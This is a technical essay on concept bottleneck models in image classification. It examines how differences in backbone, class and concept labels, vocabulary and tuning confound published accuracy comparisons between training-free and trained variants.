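# Comparing training-free and trained concept bottleneck models: how supervision and extra modules confound the results

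## What concept bottleneck models are and what "training-free" leaves out

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores its input on a list of concepts with human-readable names, such as "red crest" or "bone spur", and then computes the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and applied it to bird photographs and knee X-rays. Systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, before end-to-end networks overtook them in accuracy.

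A person can see which concepts drove a CBM's prediction and can overwrite a score that is wrong. But somebody has to label the training images with concepts, which takes more work than labelling them with classes. From 2022 on, researchers reduced this work by building CBMs from pretrained parts. Some of the resulting models need no concept labels, some need no class labels, and a few need no training on the target task at all. Papers call them post-hoc, label-free, unsupervised, zero-shot or training-free, and often rank them in one accuracy table with models that had both concept and class labels. To interpret such a table, readers need to know which labels, training and pretrained parts each model used.

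### The three parts, on one photograph

Much of this literature uses one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A CBM processes a photograph x of a cardinal, for example, using three parts.

- The backbone, a pretrained network, turns the photograph into a feature vector f(x). Its individual numbers have no readable meaning.
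- The concept layer turns f(x) into concept scores c, one for each named concept. In the simplest case it is a matrix, c = A f(x), and each row of A is a direction in feature space that stands for one concept.
- The class head turns c into class scores y, one for each species. It is usually a linear map, y = Wc + b, and the species with the highest score wins.

The table below shows the last step for three concepts and three species, using invented numbers and b = 0. The header contains the photograph's concept scores, and the body contains the weights W.

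| Species | Red body (0.9) | Crest (0.8) | Black wings (0.1) | Class score y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3.2 |
| Scarlet tanager | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Blue jay | −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Suppose the bird has flattened its crest and sits in shadow, so the crest scores 0.1 and the black wings 0.7. The tanager then scores 3.0 and the cardinal 0.6. If a birder sets the crest to 1 and the black wings to 0, the cardinal scores 3.8 and the tanager −0.2. Such corrections are called interventions, and they only make sense if the "crest" score tracks crests.

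Koh and colleagues fitted all three parts on the target task. (They write g for everything up to the concept scores and f for the class head, so their letters do not match the ones here.) For the birds, they fine-tuned an image network, Inception-v3, to predict 112 attributes and put a linear class head on top. They compared three ways of training: fitting the class head to the annotated concepts, fitting it to the concept layer's own predictions, and fitting everything jointly on a weighted sum of class error and concept error. Because the attribute annotations are noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. The species label therefore fully determines the concept labels in this training set.

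### Two reference points: zero-shot classification and the linear probe

Most of the newer models lean on CLIP, a vision-language model. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million image–text pairs so that a picture and a fitting phrase land close together in one vector space. That makes a classifier possible without any labelled example. The user writes a phrase for each class ("a photo of a cardinal"), computes its text vector t_j, and picks the class whose vector lies closest to the image:

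y_j = cos(f(x), t_j)

This is zero-shot classification. It needs the names of the 200 species and nothing else from the task.

A linear probe fits a linear classifier, y = V f(x) + b, to the same features using class labels, with no concept layer in between. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) uses a linear probe as its main baseline, fitted by logistic regression with the regularisation strength chosen by search.

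Zero-shot classification and the linear probe are useful baselines because neither uses concepts. Zero-shot classification shows how accurate the backbone is with class names alone, and the linear probe shows how accurate it is with a linear classifier trained on labels. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gap of about 25 percentage points between them over twelve datasets, using the same CLIP backbone for both. A CBM whose class head is trained on labels can therefore beat zero-shot CLIP by a wide margin even if its bottleneck reduces accuracy. The linear probe is the appropriate baseline for that model, while a CBM that uses no labels is better compared with zero-shot classification.

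### Where the concept scores and the class weights come from

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) reduces the training in the original recipe by freezing a trained backbone and finding concept directions in its feature space. For each concept, the method takes 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, fits a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups, and uses the vector perpendicular to the boundary as a row of A. If the backbone is CLIP, the text vector of the concept's name can serve as the row, so no example images are needed. The method then trains a sparse class head on class labels. A hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a residual predictor that bypasses the concepts. It runs from f(x) straight to the classes and adds its output to the class scores.

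LaBo, the model of Yang and colleagues, also takes its concept scores directly from CLIP, as dot products between image and text vectors. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller model splits them into short phrases that serve as candidate concepts. A selection step then keeps phrases that match many images of one class and few images of the others. Both the selection step and the class head require class labels, even though the concept scoring involves no training.

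Another group of methods trains the concept layer on annotations from a second model. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 lists features of each class, CLIP scores every training image on every concept, and the concept layer learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores from another backbone's features. The class head then trains on class labels. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP as the annotator with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a text prompt. In this method, class labels also affect the concept labels, because the detector's prompt for an image contains only the concepts listed for that image's class. An image of a cardinal therefore cannot receive a concept that appears only on the blue jay's list, even if the photograph shows it.

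DN-CBM reverses the order and finds the concepts before naming them. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP features from CC3M, a general collection of web images. The autoencoder rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The method then names each entry with the closest of 20,000 common English words. The same concept layer serves every task, and only the class head is trained on the target labels.

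Two methods fit nothing to the target task and solve a small optimisation problem for each image instead. If the columns of a matrix P are the text vectors of the concepts, they look for scores c that rebuild the image's feature vector from few concepts:

minimise ‖f(x) − Pc‖² + λ‖c‖₁ over c

The second term, the lasso penalty, pushes most scores to exactly zero. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) applies it to scores for 15,000 frequent words and two-word phrases from image captions. SpLiCE allows no negative scores, and before running the lasso it shifts the image vectors by a mean taken from another dataset, MSCOCO. The Z-CBM of Yamaguchi and colleagues retrieves the 2,048 noun phrases closest to the image from a bank of about five million and runs the lasso on those. Both methods then use the rebuilt vector Pc in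 place of the image vector for zero-shot classification.

EZPC and U-F²-CBM avoid the work at test time by fitting a projection beforehand, with an existing classifier as teacher. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) initializes EZPC's matrix A with the text vectors of the concepts, then adjusts it on target images until classification through the concepts matches CLIP's own zero-shot predictions. Without this adjustment, accuracy is close to zero. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) takes a similar approach for image classifiers that have no text encoder. It trains a small network to map the classifier's features into the space of a separate text encoder, MiniLM, so that similarity to the class names reproduces the classifier's output probabilities.

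The class heads of the last four methods have the same form. For Z-CBM, the score of class j is proportional to t_j · (Pc), which equals the sum over concepts i of (t_j · p_i) c_i. The weight W_ji is the similarity between the name of the class and the name of the concept. U-F²-CBM uses exactly this weight, SpLiCE adds a term for the mean image vector, and EZPC replaces the p_i with its adjusted concept directions. W does not have to be fitted to labelled birds, because its weights depend on how close the text encoder places names such as "cardinal" and "red crest".

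The table lists what each of the ten models uses. "Class labels" means labels on images from the target task. Every model that works from class names also needs a list of those names.

| Method | Backbone and its pretraining | Concept labels | Class labels | Target images used in fitting | Auxiliary modules | Optimisation at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | Inception-v3 for birds, pretrained ResNet-18 for X-rays; both fine-tuned on the task | Human | Yes | Yes, for all parts | None | None |
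| Post-hoc CBM | Frozen; CLIP ResNet-50, or a network trained on bird or skin images, depending on the dataset | Human, often from another dataset; none with CLIP text vectors | Yes, for the class head | Yes, for the class head | Residual predictor (optional) | None |
| Label-free CBM | Frozen; CLIP ResNet-50, ResNet-18 trained on CUB, or ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | From CLIP | Yes, for the class head | Yes, for concept layer and class head | GPT-3; CLIP as annotator | None |
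| LaBo | Frozen CLIP, ViT-L/14 by default | None | Yes, for concept selection and class head | Yes, for concept selection and class head | GPT-3; a model that splits sentences | None |
| VLG-CBM | Any pretrained backbone, or one trained from scratch | From Grounding DINO | Yes, for the detector's prompts and the class head | Yes, for concept layer and class head | Language model; Grounding DINO | None |
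| DN-CBM | Frozen CLIP, ResNet-50 or ViT | None | Yes, for the class head | Yes, for the class head | Sparse autoencoder trained on CC3M (its encoder is the concept layer) | None |
| SpLiCE | Frozen OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | None | None; yes with the optional linear probe | None; yes with the probe | Mean image vector from MSCOCO | Non-negative lasso for each image |
| Z-CBM | Frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 by default | None | None; yes in the version built on a linear probe | None; yes in the probe version | Searchable bank of about 5 million concepts | Retrieval and lasso for each image |
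| EZPC | Frozen CLIP ResNet-50 by default | None | None in the fitting objective | Yes, images of the seen classes | GPT-3 concept lists; CLIP's predictions as teacher | None |
| U-F²-CBM | Frozen image classifiers trained on ImageNet, some with earlier pretraining | None | None in the conversion; the backbone's own training used them | Yes, for the projection | Projection network; MiniLM; the original classifier as teacher | None |

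### Four words for four properties

A "post-hoc" CBM is built on a pretrained backbone that stays frozen. This is true of every row of the table except the original CBM (and VLG-CBM, if its backbone is trained from scratch), so the term does little to distinguish the methods. A post-hoc CBM may or may not have a trained concept layer or class head.

"Label-free" refers only to concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the term in the usual way, for CBMs whose concept labels come from a vision-language model instead of human annotators. The model that made the term popular, by Oikarinen and colleagues, still trains its class head on the class labels of the full target dataset. A reader who takes "label-free" to mean "no labels" will think the model achieved its accuracy with far less supervision than it had.

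"Unsupervised" is the most ambiguous of the four terms, because it can describe one step of a model whose other steps are supervised. Sammani and colleagues apply it to the step from concepts to classes, where W comes from text similarity, without training. But the projection network before that step is trained on the ImageNet training images, and its teacher is a classifier that learned from ImageNet's labels. The conversion doesn't use the labels directly, but it gets information from them through the teacher's output probabilities. In DN-CBM, the concept layer is unsupervised in the usual sense, since it is an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input, but the class head is an ordinary supervised classifier.

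Here, "training-free" means that no parameters are fitted on the target task. Only the zero-shot versions of SpLiCE and Z-CBM meet this definition. EZPC can classify species without training images of them, using only their names and what it learned from other classes, but it is not training-free because it fits its matrix to images of 80 per cent of the classes in a dataset. The remaining 20 per cent are kept for testing.

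A model can have some of the four properties without the others. Post-hoc CBM is post-hoc but not label-free when it uses annotated example images. If VLG-CBM's backbone is trained from scratch, the model is label-free but not post-hoc. Training-free models are always post-hoc because they need an already trained backbone, but they can still rely on human choices about concepts. In a preliminary test on birds, for example, Yamaguchi and colleagues built Z-CBM's concept bank from the 312 attribute names in CUB, which people had chosen for telling birds apart.

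"Training-free" also leaves out several things, any of which can affect accuracy. The largest is the backbone's pretraining. Web captions name species, so CLIP has presumably been trained on something close to noisy class labels for common birds. The vocabulary also takes work to build. The Z-CBM bank began as roughly 20 million phrases from four caption datasets, which filtering cut to five million. Someone also has to choose the penalty λ, the number of retrieved concepts and the wording of the prompts. And the optimisation that replaces training has to be repeated for every image. Ozdemir and colleagues, who were promoting a faster method of their own, timed the full pipelines on one graphics processor at about 6 milliseconds per image for plain CLIP, 339 for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM.

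### Confounds, and two questions a comparison can answer

A confound is a difference between two compared systems, other than the one under study, that could explain the difference in results. The table contains many. In their default configurations, for example, LaBo uses class labels, while Z-CBM uses none. LaBo also runs on CLIP ViT-L/14, which is larger than the ViT-B/32 used by Z-CBM. Its concepts come from GPT-3 descriptions of the classes it must tell apart, whereas Z-CBM selects its concepts from millions of general phrases. If LaBo scores higher, we therefore learn almost nothing about whether dot products make better concept scores than a lasso does.

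Whether that matters depends on the question. An experimenter who wants to know which way of computing concept scores is better, all else equal, must give both systems the same backbone, concept set, labels and tuning effort, and change only the concept layer. A different question is which complete system serves a particular user better. A museum with thousands of labelled bird photographs can easily train a class head and has no reason to do without one. The developer of an app whose species list changes every week may prefer a training-free model even at lower accuracy, if half a second per image is tolerable. Differences in backbone and labels are part of what these users are choosing, so a comparison of complete systems may leave them in place, as long as it states them and draws conclusions only about the complete systems.

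The two questions cannot always be separated, because some ingredients are part of a method's mechanism. LaBo and Z-CBM need a backbone with a matching text encoder, so nobody can run them unchanged on a ResNet-18 trained only on birds. Yamaguchi and colleagues also argue that the huge vocabulary is an advantage of going without training, since a trained class head cannot easily handle millions of concepts at once. On that view, cutting Z-CBM down to LaBo's concept list removes part of the method along with a confound. The reasonable response is to run both versions and say which question each one answers.

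Rao and colleagues gave all methods the same feature extractor but let each keep its own concept set, while Sammani and colleagues fixed the concept set and let the backbones differ. Both call their comparison fair, but neither isolates the mechanism.

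## What published accuracy tables mix together

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested Label-free CBM on it with a CLIP ViT-B/32 backbone and got 58.0 per cent accuracy. Rao and colleagues got 67.5 per cent with CLIP ResNet-50 and 75.4 per cent with CLIP ViT-B/16 in their tests. These scores for the same method span 17 points, about three times the gap between the best and worst of the four label-trained CBMs that Rao and colleagues compared on a single backbone, CLIP ResNet-50.

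A table that collects accuracies from different systems is observational evidence, like a comparison of patients who chose their own treatment. If healthier patients preferred the new drug, it would look good whether or not it worked. Similarly, in CBM tables, the method a paper proposes often has a stronger backbone, extra labels or more careful tuning. Such tables still have some use, because another row or another paper's table often shows how much one of these differences changes accuracy by itself, which allows a rough correction.

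### "Unsupervised" above "supervised"

The best version of U-F²-CBM classifies 86.4 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The best CLIP-based model in the same table, DN-CBM on ViT-B/16, gets 79.5 per cent. Sammani and colleagues list U-F²-CBM under "unsupervised" and DN-CBM under "supervised", and conclude that their method surpasses CBMs that had more supervision.

But only the step from concepts to classes is unsupervised. The backbone had already been trained on ImageNet's labels to distinguish the same 1,000 classes used in the test, and it then served as the teacher for the projection network. Accuracy fell to about 0.1 per cent when Sammani and colleagues gave the projection network random weights, so its training is essential. DN-CBM uses ImageNet's labels only to train a linear class head on frozen CLIP features. The two headings should arguably be swapped if they are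 meant to reflect how much of each model learned from the task's labels.

Comparing each CBM with an ordinary linear classifier on the same features helps show how much of the seven-point lead comes from the backbone. That classifier is the network's original output layer for U-F²-CBM and a linear probe for DN-CBM.

| Model and backbone | Ordinary classifier (%) | CBM (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
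| U-F²-CBM, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 2.2 |
| U-F²-CBM, ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe | 80.3 | 78.1 | 2.2 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| U-F²-CBM, ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 1.8 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 79.5 | 0.7 |
| U-F²-CBM, ConvNeXt V2 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 1.1 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 0.3 |

U-F²-CBM's lead mostly disappears when the architectures nearly match. It is 1.0 point ahead of DN-CBM on ResNet-50 and 0.2 points behind on ViT-B/16. The newer training recipe for the same ResNet-50 adds 4.2 points, about four times the ResNet-50 lead, without any change to the concept method.

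The last column even reverses the ranking, since DN-CBM stays closer to its own reference point. (That column is somewhat unfair to U-F²-CBM, which has to manage without a fitted class head. The CLIP probes on ImageNet also come from CLIP's developers, who did their own tuning.)

The ResNet-50 pair is still not a controlled comparison, because the two backbones were pretrained on different data. CLIP was trained on 400 million images with web captions, while the U-F²-CBM backbone was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images labelled with the test classes. Sammani and colleagues count having 400 times fewer images as a handicap that their method overcame. But the smaller dataset seems to be the better preparation for this test, since the ImageNet network leads CLIP's linear probe by 2.8 points before concepts are added. The difference in pretraining therefore favours U-F²-CBM by more than its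 final margin.

The choice of projection network probably also favours Sammani and colleagues' method slightly. They compared four designs on ResNet-50, with accuracies from 72.48 to 75.80 per cent. They also report 75.80 per cent as their accuracy on the validation images, so they seem to have compared the designs on the images used for the final score. Rao and colleagues chose DN-CBM's settings on a separate held-out set.

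The concept sets almost certainly differ between rows of Sammani and colleagues' table, although they state that every method used the same list, the 20,000 most common English words. For the five methods that both teams list, all ten ImageNet accuracies on CLIP ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are identical to those of Rao and colleagues, who gave each baseline its own concept set and copied three of the ten figures from the baselines' original papers. Rerunning the methods with a different vocabulary would be very unlikely to reproduce all ten figures.

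The choice of concept list could change accuracy by several points. When Sammani and colleagues replaced the common words with concepts written by a language model, the accuracy of U-F²-CBM on ViT-B/16 fell from 79.3 to 76.4 per cent. That is below LaBo (78.9) and CDM (79.3), another CLIP-based CBM with a trained class head. Nobody has shown how much LaBo or CDM would gain from the common words. Their class heads are fitted to labels, so they might compensate for a poor list, which fixed text similarities can't do. The question matters least for DN-CBM, which uses its word list only to name concepts it has already found.

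#### A misfiled row and some missing ones

DCLIP is listed under "supervised" but should not be, because it fits nothing to ImageNet. It uses GPT-3 to generate a few visual descriptions of each class, averages CLIP's similarity between the image and those descriptions, and picks the class with the highest average. Its accuracy in tests by Rao and colleagues is consistent with this. DCLIP gets 59.6 per cent on CLIP ResNet-50, the same as zero-shot CLIP, and 68.0 on ViT-B/16, where zero-shot CLIP gets 68.6. A class head trained on labels would have added around ten points. DCLIP therefore has the least ImageNet supervision of any model in the table, and U-F²-CBM's 14-point lead over it on ResNet-50 is a lead over a training-free model.

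The table also leaves out strong competitors. For CLIP's larger ViT-L/14, Sammani and colleagues list only two versions of a method called DCBM, which score 77.9 and 77.8 per cent. They note that their model on a small network, EfficientNetV2-S, scores 83.0, which is 5.1 points above the better DCBM version. But on the same CLIP backbone, Rao and colleagues report 83.4 for CDM, 83.6 for DN-CBM and 84.0 for LaBo, all higher than the small network's score. U-F²-CBM's best versions still beat all three, using backbones that score 87 per cent or more before conversion.

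The same thing happens on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Sammani and colleagues report 51.6 per cent for U-F²-CBM with ResNet-50 and 53.4 with DenseNet-161. They compare these results with DCLIP, Label-free CBM and CDM, the best of which reaches 52.7, but leave out DN-CBM. Rao and colleagues report 53.5 for DN-CBM with CLIP ResNet-50 and 55.1 with CLIP ViT-B/16. Between the two ResNet-50 versions, DN-CBM therefore leads by about two points on Places365, although U-F²-CBM leads by one on ImageNet.

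For DTD, a dataset of 47 textures, Sammani and colleagues built their own baseline by training a linear classifier on CLIP's concept scores. With ViT-B/16, the baseline reached 61.9 per cent accuracy and the best U-F²-CBM reached 68.9. Yamaguchi and colleagues got 74.3 per cent on DTD from Label-free CBM, using a smaller CLIP model. The two teams may have split the data differently, but the 12-point gap between Label-free CBM and the baseline suggests that the baseline was weak.

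#### The user who already has a classifier

Sammani and colleagues have a reasonable answer to much of this. Their intended user has a specialised classifier that works well and wants to understand it. If CLIP supplies the concept labels, the explanation describes the images as CLIP represents them and inherits CLIP's faults, such as its tendency to be misled by words written in the picture. The user might then as well replace the classifier with a CLIP-based CBM. U-F²-CBM leaves the classifier frozen and needs no labels for the conversion, which runs on one consumer graphics card.

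This user already has the strong backbone, so it isn't a confound for them, and the relevant number is the loss in the last column of the table above. Sammani and colleagues converted 40 classifiers. The projection step lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, and the complete CBM is one to two points below the original in most cases where they report both figures. None of the objections undermines this result, because each converted classifier is compared with its own original. The result doesn't depend on any comparison with CLIP-based models, and it isn't evidence that going without supervision improves accuracy.

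### A fitted projection against methods at their default settings

EZPC, Z-CBM and SpLiCE all ran on CLIP ResNet-50 in the tests of Ozdemir and colleagues, which removes the largest confound of the previous comparison. EZPC has its seen classes (80 per cent of each dataset) to fit its matrix on, and every model must then choose among all the classes, seen and unseen. The summary figure is the harmonic mean of the accuracy S on seen classes and the accuracy U on unseen ones:

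H = 2SU / (S + U)

H is low whenever accuracy on either seen or unseen classes is low, so a model can't get a high H by always guessing seen classes. On CUB, a bird dataset, plain CLIP has an H of 0.474, EZPC 0.465, Z-CBM 0.189 and SpLiCE 0.070.

EZPC, which learns a projection, is more than twice as accurate as the training-free alternatives. But it was trained on photographs of 160 of the 200 species, while the other two methods were trained on none. EZPC also scores higher on the remaining 40 species, with 0.473 against 0.195 for Z-CBM, but these are birds photographed in the same style, so a matrix fitted to the other 160 species is already adapted to this kind of picture. EZPC's concept list for CUB also includes phrases that GPT-3 wrote from the names of the dataset's species.

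In a second, fairer experiment, Ozdemir and colleagues fitted the matrix on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, and applied it without further fitting to CUB and to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday classes. EZPC is therefore training-free on these two datasets. In this test, however, they compared it only with CLIP, not with Z-CBM or SpLiCE.

The missing rows can be estimated. Since 80 per cent of the classes are seen and 20 per cent are unseen, the accuracy over all classes is approximately 0.8S + 0.2U, where S and U are the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. For CLIP, this gives 47.1 per cent on CUB and 38.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, the same as in the cross-dataset test, so the two experiments are comparable.

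| Model (all on CLIP ResNet-50) | Images used in fitting | CUB (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP zero-shot | None | 47.1 | 38.7 |
| EZPC | Seen classes of the same dataset | 46.0 | 38.2 |
| EZPC | ImageNet-100 | 46.1 | 36.3 |
| Z-CBM | None | 18.5 | 34.0 |
| SpLiCE | None | 9.1 | 25.8 |

EZPC does just as well on the CUB bird dataset when it is trained without any CUB images. On CIFAR-100, training on the target images adds about two points of accuracy, nearly half of EZPC's lead over Z-CBM.

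Tuning is the next suspect. Ozdemir and colleagues ran Z-CBM and SpLiCE with the default settings of their official code. For EZPC, they adjusted the weight that controls how closely the matrix must reproduce CLIP's predictions. It is 1 on three datasets and 5 on CUB and Places365, where they found that 5 gave better results. This favours EZPC, but probably not by much. On ImageNet-100, an increase from 1 to 10 raises the harmonic mean only from 0.682 to 0.695. (And on Places365, Z-CBM is slightly ahead anyway, with 0.357 against 0.352.)

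The default settings of SpLiCE and Z-CBM could matter far more. Both use a lasso penalty, which makes the explanation shorter but the rebuilt image vector less exact. EZPC has no such penalty, and on ImageNet-100 an average of 490 concepts per image contribute more than a small threshold to its prediction. Comparing accuracy at equal numbers of concepts would be more informative and would presumably narrow the gap.

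#### Why does Z-CBM do so badly here?

Z-CBM scores 29 points below CLIP on CUB in this table. In the paper that introduced Z-CBM, it matched CLIP on birds and on average over twelve datasets, using ViT-B/32. The two results can't both represent the method's general performance, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

Accuracy over all 200 species does not involve the harmonic mean and shows the same collapse, so the scoring is not the cause. A weaker backbone cannot fully explain the collapse either, because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the same ResNet-50 is still 47 per cent.

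The interaction between the backbone and the settings is a better candidate. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the penalty λ on a sample of ImageNet training images and kept it for all experiments. They compared Z-CBM with zero-shot classification on five backbones, all of them vision transformers. CLIP's ResNet-50 produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, twice as many as ViT-B/32, and Z-CBM has to rebuild them from the same 2,048 retrieved phrases. A penalty that allows a good reconstruction of the shorter vectors may give a poor one for the longer vectors.

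Ozdemir and colleagues may also have used a smaller concept bank than the full five million phrases. That would lower accuracy, but judging by the original tests, not by enough to explain the difference. In those tests, the smallest bank, with 45,000 phrases, lowered accuracy on birds by five points.

The differences across datasets are consistent with Z-CBM reconstructing image vectors too coarsely, whatever the cause. Its harmonic mean is barely below CLIP's on Places365, but 4 points lower on CIFAR-100, 7 on the full ImageNet and 29 on CUB. A coarse reconstruction may be enough to distinguish a kitchen from a beach but not two kinds of sparrow. This is still a guess. Running Z-CBM on ResNet-50 with several values of λ would test it and take little compute.

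EZPC's result against CLIP is more solid than its results against Z-CBM and SpLiCE. A linear map fitted to CLIP's predictions keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on most of these datasets (it loses about five points on the full ImageNet) and also works on a dataset it was not fitted to. But EZPC's closeness to CLIP mainly measures how well it reproduces CLIP's predictions. When Ozdemir and colleagues dropped the part of the objective that keeps the matrix near the concepts' text vectors, the harmonic mean on ImageNet-100 rose to 0.693, the same as CLIP's. High accuracy therefore does not show that the concepts have kept their meaning. In the table, Z-CBM and SpLiCE do badly on birds with this backbone at these settings.

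### A DINOv2 model against Label-free CBM

The third table compares two trained models and comes from *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025). In that paper, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi study whether sparse autoencoders find the same concept directions as a supervised CBM. They need an accurate CBM as a reference, so they check the accuracy of theirs in an appendix. It reaches 80.30 per cent on ImageNet with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels. They give 71.95 per cent for Label-free CBM and write that their model consistently outperforms earlier ones, whatever the architecture.

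They do not say which backbone they used for the 71.95 result. In the original work, Oikarinen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If the 71.95 result also used that backbone, the two rows differ in at least five ways.

| Ingredient | CBM on DINOv2 | Label-free CBM | Which model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 model |
| Concept labels | From the VLG-CBM project, then made identical for all images of a class | From CLIP, separately for each image | DINOv2 model |
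| Training of the concept layer | Jointly with the class head, on concept and class labels | To match CLIP's scores, without class labels | DINOv2 model |
| Class head | Linear | Linear, with most weights at zero | DINOv2 model |
| Number of concepts | 3,545 | Up to 4,751 | Label-free CBM, slightly |

Rocchi and colleagues take a majority vote on the concept labels within each class, as Koh and colleagues did for birds, so every image in a class has the same labels. This helps accuracy, whether or not a concept is visible in a particular photograph.

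Four of the five differences favour the same model, so the eight-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them. In another row of the appendix table, Rocchi and colleagues get 77.95 per cent with the same procedure on a ResNet-50, so switching to DINOv2 accounts for only about two of the eight points. But their ResNet-50 uses the newer training recipe, which Sammani and colleagues found makes the plain classifier 4.2 points more accurate than the old recipe does. If Label-free CBM used a ResNet-50 trained with the old recipe, the change in recipe could explain most of the other six points.

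On CUB, the backbone matters much more. The CBM of Rocchi and colleagues gets 84.39 per cent with DINOv2, 72.79 with ResNet-50 and 69.70 with ViT-B/16, while Label-free CBM is listed at 74.31. Contrary to the statement in the text, the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 versions are less accurate than the older Label-free CBM, even though they learned from human annotations of 168 bird attributes and it had none. The DINOv2 version leads Label-free CBM by ten points, but this is less than the 15-point spread between backbones within the same method. These results don't show whether human concept labels help or harm accuracy, because the two methods also use different backbones and concept lists.

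Rocchi and colleagues' claim to outperform earlier methods therefore fails. They can still use their CBM as a reference model, because it is reasonably accurate.

U-F²-CBM offers a better comparison for their ImageNet results, because Sammani and colleagues converted what appear to be the same three pretrained networks. On the newer ResNet-50, the jointly trained CBM scores 77.95 per cent and U-F²-CBM 78.1. The figures are 78.12 and 79.3 on ViT-B/16, and 80.30 and 82.6 on DINOv2. U-F²-CBM, which uses no concept labels, is thus level on ResNet-50 and ahead on the other two by at most 2.3 points. Its lead may well come from having 20,000 concepts instead of 3,545.

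## Experiments that change the labels, the backbone or the vocabulary

Two rows of a published table usually differ in several ways, so even a careful correction for those differences is rough. Anyone with the code can instead run one system twice and change only one thing. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this for class labels, running Z-CBM once without any training and once on top of a trained linear probe. Both runs used the same backbone (CLIP ViT-B/32), concept bank and lasso penalty.

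### One model with and without class labels

Z-CBM first retrieves the 2,048 phrases closest to the photograph. A lasso regression then finds concept scores c for which the weighted sum of the phrase vectors, Pc, comes close to the image vector f(x). Yamaguchi and colleagues timed the whole process at about 55 milliseconds per image, of which the regression takes 49. (Ozdemir and colleagues measured ten times as much, so the speed evidently depends a lot on the set-up.)

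Neither step uses the classes. They come in only afterwards, when the model computes class scores from the rebuilt vector:

without labels: y_j = cos(Pc, t_j)

with labels: y_j = v_j · (Pc) + b_j

Here t_j is the text vector of the class name, and v_j and b_j are the weights of a linear probe fitted to labelled images. For a given photograph, both versions have the same concept scores c and differ only in the class head.

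The table gives average accuracy over twelve datasets, which include birds, cars, food, textures, satellite images and ImageNet. All rows use CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Model | Class names only (%) | Class head trained on labels (%) | Gain from labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without concepts | 53.73 | 78.98 | 25.25 |
| Z-CBM | 54.28 | 78.31 | 24.03 |
| CDM | – | 76.39 | – |
| Label-free CBM | – | 74.87 | – |
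| LaBo | – | 74.04 | – |

The untrained Z-CBM trails CDM, which has a class head trained on labels, by 22.11 points (54.28 vs. 76.39). When Z-CBM also has a class head trained on labels, it leads by 1.92 points (78.31 vs. 76.39). The labelled head adds 24.03 points to Z-CBM, more than twelve times the difference that remains between the methods. A table containing only the untrained Z-CBM and CDM could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that Z-CBM's way of computing concepts is far worse.

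The first two rows compare CLIP with and without concepts, and with and without labels. Adding concepts raises accuracy by 0.55 points without labels and lowers it by 0.67 points with them. Adding labels raises it by 24 or 25 points, with or without concepts.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, got the same reversal with PCBM-ReD, another model that rebuilds CLIP's image vectors from concept vectors. Their averages cover eleven datasets and use the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. With class names only, PCBM-ReD reaches 69.73 per cent, which is 15.99 points below LaBo's 85.72. With a trained class head it reaches 86.97 and leads LaBo by 1.25. The labels are worth 17.24 points here. (Without class labels, PCBM-ReD is still not training-free, because it finds its concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on images from the target dataset.)

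#### How far to trust the averages

The gain from labels varies widely between datasets. For Z-CBM, it is 2.6 points on both pet breeds and SUN397 scenes, 5.3 on ImageNet, 20 on birds and 55 on satellite images. Web captions presumably name dog breeds far more often than they describe land use seen from above, so the text encoder is more useful on pets. The 24-point average is therefore not a reliable estimate of what training would add on a new task.

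Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects in 101 categories, also looks faulty. Zero-shot CLIP scores only 24.5 per cent on it, although the same model scores 61.9 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The linear probe scores 95.7 on Caltech-101. A mistake in the list of class names would produce this pattern, since the probe does not use the names. Caltech-101 accounts for 5.8 of the 24 points. The ranking still reverses without it. Untrained Z-CBM trails CDM by 17.5 points but leads by 2.1 with the labelled head, a gain of 19.6 from the labels.

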